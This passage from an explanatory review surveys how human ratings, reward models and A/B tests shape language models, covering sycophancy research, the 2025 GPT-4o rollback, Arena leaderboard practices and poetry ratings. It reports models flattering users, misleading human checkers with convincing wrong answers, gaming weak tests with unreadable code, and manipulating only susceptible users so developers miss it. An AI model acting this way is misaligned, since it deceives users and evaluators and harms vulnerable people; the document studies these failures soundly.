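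Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing human comparisons and found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues later found that people rate advice higher when it takes their side.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns this preference into more sycophancy. They took a set of questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and had a language model write 128 answers to each, 64 that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

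The researchers then applied best-of-n selection to a model's ordinary answers. As the number of answers to pick from grew, the chosen answer agreed with the mistake more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. So the same reward model can make a language model more sycophantic on one question and more truthful on another. The effect is small when the language model gives nearly the same verdict every time, because the answers to pick from differ little.

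A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when raters favour agreement in most of the votes it is trained on. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. Agreement wins 54% of the votes. But the Bradley–Terry model uses log-odds, and the average log-odds for agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average score. Including some excellent corrections in the comparisons could therefore help more than asking raters to be less easily flattered. The 95% and 45% figures from Sharma and colleagues also suggest that much depends on how well a correction is written.

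Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If $t$ again measures how hard training pushes, the smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from growing is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

where each $m$ is the average of $e^{tr}$ over the starting model's answers of that kind. The penalty lowers the scores of agreeing answers just enough to keep them as common as they were before training. Shapira and colleagues proved this but did not test it. They note that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-n selection. The weak point is the program that detects agreement, since a model may learn to agree in ways that it misses.

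They also conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophancy than ratings from someone else, because a user with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. If so, thumbs-up clicks and arena votes have more of this bias than paid raters' judgements. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

### How much of sycophancy comes from ratings?

Recent measurements suggest that ratings are only one source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows three measures of sycophancy: how often the model drops a correct answer when the user objects, how often it echoes the user's opinion on a disputed question (50% would be neutral), and how often it affirms the user or avoids challenging them when giving personal advice.

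| Measure | Model | After pretraining | After imitation | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoes opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
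| Affirms the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in another four. The average change across all nine was close to zero. The largest increase after imitation training was in how often OLMo 3 echoed opinions, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards and no ratings.

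This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' prediction that training on a reward model will increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. It is also evidence against the common assumption that raters' preference for agreement is the main cause. But ratings may also have had an indirect effect, because the developers of these models took many of their imitation examples from larger models that had already gone through preference training. In all three model families, the winning answers in the preference data also activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy more strongly than the losing answers did. Yang and colleagues could study only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because few developers publish every stage of training.

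Another explanation for the conflicting results is that researchers use "sycophancy" both for switching to a user's answer and for shifting towards it, even without switching. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions, measuring how strongly each model favoured its own answer as well as whether it switched. Suppose a user's suggestion makes a wrong answer ten times more likely relative to the right one. A model that had favoured the right answer by 20 to 1 will keep it, while one that had favoured it by 5 to 1 will switch, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

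With this measure, Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when they met a plain objection, such as "Are you sure?". Every model with further training abandoned its answers more often than its pretrained version did, however firmly it had held them. This further training includes imitation as well as preferences, so the result doesn't show that ratings alone taught the models to give in.

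### Persuading without being right

People have limited time and knowledge for checking answers, so a model might learn to win approval by making its mistakes harder to find. Wen and colleagues tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about long stories and generated an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs. People judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. The 35 readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the story, and the ten programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

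| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

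The models' accuracy hardly changed, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. In the first row, readers were wrong more than half the time. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people typically tried. People spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

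The programming model's reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which stood in for human judgement. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so checkable rewards are one remedy. A detector that looked for deception inside models did little better than chance on the programming model's bad programs, though it had identified those of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.

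However, the experiment on stories has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The language model received only a short opening section during training, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Because the reward models couldn't recognise a correct answer and the language model usually couldn't find one, the language model could learn little except how to argue more persuasively.

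Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Arena reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the study with human readers or rerun the version with the other reward model. They also found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems, a smaller fault that could also have favoured dense, unreadable code.

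Wen and colleagues' measurements of people still hold for the models they trained, which did mislead people. The replication shows that this happened under conditions a competent developer would try to avoid. The risk is therefore greatest where neither the rater nor the reward model can check the facts, as when a home baker judges advice about dough. This experiment directly supports reducing that risk by giving raters and reward models the material they need to check an answer.

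### Learning which users to manipulate

Chandna and colleagues distinguish ratings by paid annotators from ratings by users, and think the incentive for models to mislead raters is better established when the raters are users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and others trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that imitated ordinary chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback.

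They did so even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. The models learned to recognise these users from the conversation and behaved acceptably with everyone else. This allowed them to gain approval from the susceptible users without losing it from the other 98%. A developer who tests such a model on typical users will probably see nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, making the manipulation subtler. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often real users' feedback rewards it.

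### Sameness

A model can also learn to give everyone nearly the same answer. Votes on individual answers don't reveal this fault, because a reader who enjoys a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias doesn't know how many other people received one too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced that pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

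Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters contribute to sameness by preferring typical text, meaning text that a pretrained model is likely to produce. They compared answers that were equally correct and found that the more typical one tended to get the higher rating. If $q$ is everything else that raters value, the rating becomes

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

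They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Putting this rating into the formula for the best possible model under RLHF gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good and the starting model tells them 60% and 40% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6, and a slight preference for the familiar raises the first joke's share to 92% after training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that this would happen even with a reward model that predicted people's preferences perfectly.

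Other evidence also indicates that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which imitation training preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, for between 40 and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning. This is harmless if the shared answer is correct, but a serious limitation in fiction or brainstorming. Not every stage of training necessarily reduces variety, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that imitation training can make a model's answers either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

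Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A user who wants a joke asks for five, with a probability for each, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In their tests of creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends the method for generating training data, but warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful answers.

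A later experiment helps explain why asking a model to describe the options works better than asking it for one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options. They gave the same option more than 94% of the time. In some cases the favourite was over a million times more probable than the alternative, so turning up the model's randomness setting could not make the choice even. The paper attributes this to instruction training in general, of which preference training is only a part.

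### Automated raters with stronger tastes than people

Reward models and AI judges can exaggerate or reverse human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Models that predict preferences chose the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases and departed from human preferences in about 40%. On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). Where humans didn't prefer a feature, correcting the human raters would not have removed the model's preference for it.

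To correct this bias, researchers trained the models further on generated pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature is marked as the worse one. The models then departed from human preferences 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%, and their scores on a general test of reward models changed little.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured five AI judges' preference for formatting by giving them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close at 53%, but the other four judges chose it between 73 and 97% of the time. With only two annotators and 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points or more. The judges at the top of the range clearly preferred markdown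 more strongly than these two annotators did, but the evidence for the one at 73% is weak.

The AI judges' preference for length varied more. Soumik padded answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, then subtracted the share of choices for the short version from the share for the padded one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to one that he had cut short, so even those that favoured padding could detect missing content. Developers need to test the particular judge they use, and these figures may not apply to the newer models that have replaced these five.

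When the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was asked to reason step by step before choosing, its preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49 on the same kind of scale. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 87% on a set of difficult pairs in which the worse answer has more surface appeal. A more elaborate procedure added a rubric and judged each pair in both orders, declaring a tie if the verdicts differed. It raised Llama 3.3's agreement with human votes from 65.0% to 69.5% but lowered its accuracy on the difficult pairs from 66.5% to 53.5%, partly because ties replaced correct verdicts. Soumik therefore recommends different procedures for matching human votes and for finding the better answer. A developer who checked the judge only against human votes would have chosen the procedure that was worse at the second task.

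## Ratings in products and public leaderboards

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after test users had responded well to it. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Much of the evidence about what went wrong comes from two OpenAI posts, and the rest comes from newspaper reports that rely largely on unnamed employees.

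### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to ChatGPT's training separately and then combines them into one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory of earlier chats and recent data. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the final version. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users, who preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

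OpenAI writes in the longer of its two posts that a few of its own testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, by contrast, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company heard an objection and launched anyway because users responded well. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

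The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up clicks and had just trained the model to get them. A good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or only more pleasing. An independent check would have needed a measure the training had not rewarded, such as the testers' opinion or a test of whether the model corrects users' mistakes.

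The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI's posts describe only this launch, so they don't show how reliable the testers are in general. To measure that, OpenAI would have to count the updates that testers disliked but that turned out well, including any that would have been delayed if testers had a veto.

It is also unclear why users liked HH in the test but complained about it after the release. OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy praise in one answer but tire of it after 20. But the complaints also came from a different group than the test users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, so most users may have still liked the model.

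### Which signal was to blame?

OpenAI's two posts describe the role of thumbs-up clicks differently. The first presents them as a routine part of how the company teaches its models, while the second calls them an additional signal in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had used the clicks differently before the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who comments on AI, inferred that this was the first time the company had used them in this way.

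In the posts, OpenAI was also cautious about the cause. Its early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded more firmly that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The clearest test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and change nothing else, but neither post reports such a test.

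The problem had also started before April. The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most sycophantic version but did not return users to a neutral one.

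A Wall Street Journal investigation by Sam Schechner and colleagues suggests that ratings had shaped GPT-4o for much longer. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reproduces the article, reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Some employees warned that relying on it too heavily could make the model unsafe.

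People who worked on early versions of GPT-4o said that those trained heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company entered one anonymously on Arena, it did far better than they had expected. Training may have increased surface appeal without improving quality as measured by those tests. It may also have brought useful improvements that the tests don't measure, such as clearer explanations or a better grasp of what users meant. The published accounts don't include the scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from such improvements.

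Subtle habits can spread through training without any test detecting them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. A single mention can be charming, and the company noticed the habit only as it grew over several generations of models. OpenAI attributes it to small incentives in training, which need not have come from human ratings. A rater who sees one flattering answer can similarly miss the fault, because it may become obvious only over many conversations.

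### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to include tests for sycophancy in its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes allow other evidence to override users' ratings, but they don't specify how serious a tester's concern must be to stop a release.

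OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It said it cares less about how much time people spend in the product than about whether they accomplish what they came to do. But it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

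A developer can't tell from return visits whether a chatbot is helpful or flattering, and HH had done well on this measure too. The home baker may not come back if the first answer fixes her bread, but she may return with another dense loaf if it leads her to buy the wrong flour. She may also return because the first answer was good and she now wants help with her pastry. The developer needs to know how the bread turned out to tell these cases apart.

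In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as its default model with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable and less fond of emoji. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, a team from the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The users and the psychiatrists can both be correct, because a model can be safer and also less enjoyable to talk to.

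Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", saying, for example, that OpenAI should be at the top of Arena's ranking. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* interprets this as a decision to rely on user feedback instead of professional review. The published quotations don't go that far, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

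### How much harm did it do?

The worst reported consequences involve mental health crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had one during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was generally available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, though earlier and later versions of GPT-4o may have contributed. Families have sued OpenAI. The company and some others say it isn't yet clear how far AI causes such crises or whether those affected would have become ill anyway.

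Case reports like these can show that a failure happened and help explain how, but they can't show how common it is. Journalists look for people who came to harm, and users who had a good experience have little reason to contact a newspaper or a lawyer. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. Without an estimate for similar people who don't use ChatGPT, the figure doesn't show how many of those 560,000 the chatbot made worse.

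Even a large A/B test could easily miss an effect on such a small group. Suppose 0.07% of people normally show these signs, and a company compares 100,000 users of a new version with 100,000 users of the old one. It would expect 70 cases with the old version, and 84 with the new one if the new version raised the rate by a fifth. Chance often produces a gap that large, so the company couldn't be confident that the rate had changed. Across 800 million users, the same increase would add 112,000 cases. Average ratings would be even less likely to reveal it, especially if the people affected enjoyed the conversations.

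### Companion apps and return visits

Entertainment products have a better reason to optimise for engagement, since people use them mainly to enjoy themselves. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert, Raina and colleagues trained a reward model on the behaviour of the app's users. They labelled the chatbot's messages automatically according to how users reacted, instead of asking for ratings. The app then used best-of-n selection at every turn of a conversation, sending the reply with the highest predicted engagement.

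The researchers tested the method on groups of 10,000 new users. The average conversation became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30% for a chatbot based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. A 30% increase would mean, for example, that 26 out of every 100 new users stayed instead of 20. The company compared users on the new and old versions at the same time, so this is good evidence that the selection method increased engagement.

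These results don't show whether people were better off. A longer conversation can mean the story was absorbing or the chatbot kept misunderstanding the user, and retention counts people who enjoy the app the same as people who want to stop using it. The study also didn't measure what users would otherwise have done with the time, such as sleeping or seeing friends. Asking people a few weeks later whether they were glad they had used the app would help, though someone who has become attached to a character may not judge impartially.

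*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In controlled experiments, such replies increased how much people chatted after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The study doesn't establish that the apps learned these tactics from training on engagement, since developers could also have written them into a character's instructions. But a system that selected replies by how long users stayed would favour these replies.

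OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already lonely may use chatbots more. In either case, a measure based on the amount of use gives the most weight to the people who are doing worst.

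It is unclear how many general-purpose chatbots rely on such measures. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that user retention is probably the main measure in A/B tests of both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. There is good evidence that return visits matter to OpenAI, but not that they matter most. The argument about Gemini rests on Google's general reputation for A/B testing and on users' reports of occasionally chatting with a noticeably different model.

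### Llama 4 Maverick

Public leaderboards give developers another reason to optimise for votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it announced that a version of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard, putting it in second place. This was an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the model that developers could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers missed it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it gave long, enthusiastic answers with many emoji.

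LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. LMArena changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which entered at about 32nd place. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on the leaderboard. Meta also denied a separate allegation that it had trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests.

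Visitors preferred the experimental version's answers without knowing which model had written them. Much of the criticism treated the incident as cheating, but the misleading part was using that version's score to promote a different model. The fall from second to 32nd can't be attributed entirely to style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways and many closely matched models ranked between them. A fairer test of style would have been to rewrite the downloadable model's answers in the experimental version's tone and ask voters to compare them with the originals.

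### Testing many variants in private

Meta had tested many more versions than the two that became public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of about 5,800 Arena contests between January and March 2025 and looked for models under codenames. They attributed 27 of these to Meta in the period before Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten, and the start-up Reka had one. They found none from universities. They consider their counts conservative because they covered only some of Arena's leaderboards.

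A developer that tests 27 variants and releases the one with the highest score is applying best-of-n selection to whole models. Some of the winner's lead will be luck, because each score is based on a limited number of votes. The rest reflects a real preference among voters for that variant. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 Elo-style points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring of the 27 would then score about 45 points above the average variant, of which about 36 would be real and nine would be luck.

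Only the lucky part gradually disappears as new votes come in. If Arena combined the test votes with an equal number of new ones, the nine points would fall to between four and five. More voting would not remove the other 36 points, even if they came entirely from a more cheerful tone.

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the size of the advantage, but they report the results inconsistently. In a summary of their findings, testing ten variants raises the highest score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The mathematics of best-of-n selection shows that testing more variants raises the expected highest score, but these figures are not a reliable guide to how much.

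They also ran two live tests. In the first, they entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a developer could still gain a few places by entering a model twice and keeping the better result. In the second test, two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their margins overlap, but if these are the usual 95% intervals, chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. Each version had done slightly better on different benchmarks, so choosing between them by votes probably affected which abilities the public entry had.

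Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer contests than commercial rivals did. Cohere also entered four private variants for the study's experiments.

### The operators' reply

LMArena disputed the study soon after its release. It said that its policy prevents developers from simply reporting their highest test score, because LMArena publishes a score only for a model that the developer releases. It also compared the simulation to complaining that the basketball player Stephen Curry has an unfair advantage because he shoots three-pointers better than the league average. Curry's record reflects his ability, and the best variant may likewise be the one that people actually prefer.

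This is a good reply to the claim that the whole gain is a statistical illusion. If the variants differ and the winner keeps attracting votes after release, most of its lead may be real. The reply is less convincing on fairness between companies, because a developer with 27 entries can find out what voters like before choosing one, which a developer with a single entry can't do. LMArena answered that any developer may submit more models and that submitting fewer doesn't mean being treated unfairly. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only when they asked about it, and they take the absence of private models from universities as a sign that not everyone knew. Testing many variants also costs money, so an equal right to do it would still favour large companies.

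The two sides also disagreed about access to data. A developer whose model takes part in a contest usually receives the visitor's prompt, which it can use to improve later models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models made up about 41% of its contests. The disagreement comes mostly from different definitions of "open". The 8.9% covers only models whose developers publish their data and code as well as the weights. Including models with only published weights, such as Llama, Singh and colleagues' figure is 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's.

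Some companies' models were also tested more often than others. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of all contests, while the highest figure for Reka was 3.3%. The extra contests give developers more prompts to learn from, though a site may have good reasons to show new and popular models more often, since it needs votes to rank them and visitors may want to try them.

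To test whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of Arena data and other instructions. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark that uses prompts from Arena. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%. The widely quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase between these two win rates. The benefit on other tasks was limited, which suggests that a model can improve considerably on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask without improving much elsewhere. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a model would rise on the public leaderboard.

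Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the scores of every variant it tests and limit each company to a small number at once, such as three. Publishing all the scores would let readers see whether a top result was the best of two attempts or of 27. But it could also discourage companies from testing early versions, a practice LMArena regards as beneficial to its visitors and to developers. As a compromise, Arena could publish only the number of variants. Readers could then estimate how much of a lead might be luck, although they still would not know how much of the rest came from style. Retesting the chosen model using only votes cast after its release would remove the part due to luck.

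### Arena as a business

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in 2025 and started selling evaluations to AI developers that September, so its customers include companies that it ranks. This doesn't mean that it adjusts the ranking in their favour, and its business depends heavily on its reputation for neutrality. But selling to developers gives it a reason to offer them the private testing that Singh and colleagues criticise, because developers value detailed information about what people prefer.

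By 2026, Arena also had AutoEval, a reward model trained on its votes. It removes the main practical limit on best-of-n selection, which is the number of votes needed. Testing 27 variants on the public site takes many thousands of votes, but a reward model can compare hundreds in an afternoon. A developer would still need new votes to check the results because of the risk of overoptimisation.

Arena has also begun to look at measures other than votes, such as task completion and error rates. These suit AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as building a website or researching a purchase. A visitor can't easily compare two agents by reading their final messages, since both may claim to have succeeded. Whether the new measures avoid the biases of ratings depends on who or what decides that a task is complete. A confident summary won't affect the result if a program checks that every link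 on the website works. But a visitor who decides after a quick look at the home page is still giving a preference rating.

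## Expert and lay judgements of creative work

No program can check whether a poem is good, so the closest thing to an outside standard for creative work is usually the opinion of people trained in it. When trained and untrained readers judge the same texts, researchers can see where a model that learns from untrained readers' ratings would depart from what trained readers value. Experts can be biased too, so neither group is right by definition.

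### ChatGPT against famous poets

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh reported that lay readers rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by ten well-known poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. According to *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), Porter and Machery chose five fairly short and not very famous poems by each poet. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for a short poem in the style of the same poet and used its first five attempts, good or bad.

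According to the press release *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, 1,634 people in the first experiment each read ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations, and guessed which were which. They did slightly worse than chance. Nature Asia reports that the five poems readers most often judged to be AI-generated were all by human poets. In the second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Readers who believed that AI had written the poems rated them lower than readers who believed a person had, regardless of who actually wrote them. Smithsonian Magazine notes that readers who knew nothing about the authorship rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average than the human poets'.

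Porter and Machery think that ChatGPT's poems were rated higher partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about who wrote each poem, they used the phrase "doesn't make sense" more often for the human poems. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year at most, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they judged. Readers with little time or interest for studying a poem will tend to prefer one they can understand right away.

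Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts this explanation but disputes that the two kinds of poem are indistinguishable. Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems used the same few forms. A reader who attributed all Shakespearean sonnets, single couplets and poems in four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB to ChatGPT would be right about 88% of the time. Davis wrote this rule after seeing the poems, so it should do well on them, but it also correctly classified as human 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. The participants probably failed because they didn't know what ChatGPT's verse looks like. Davis expects that they would have scored very well after seeing five examples of each kind.

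Davis also suspects that the choice of poets helped ChatGPT, since few of them wrote for a mass audience. Readers might have rated Robert Frost or Rudyard Kipling more highly. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which few people can read without help. ChatGPT also sometimes copied the poets' own work. One of its Chaucer poems was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one of its Dickinson poems began with a whole stanza she wrote.

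Readers may still have reported accurately what they liked. Davis thinks it is close to an objective truth that Whitman's own poem is better than the imitation, but he allows that preferring the cheery, shallow imitation "may be perfectly reasonable". In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, a poetry professor also suggests that the result may be a matter of taste.

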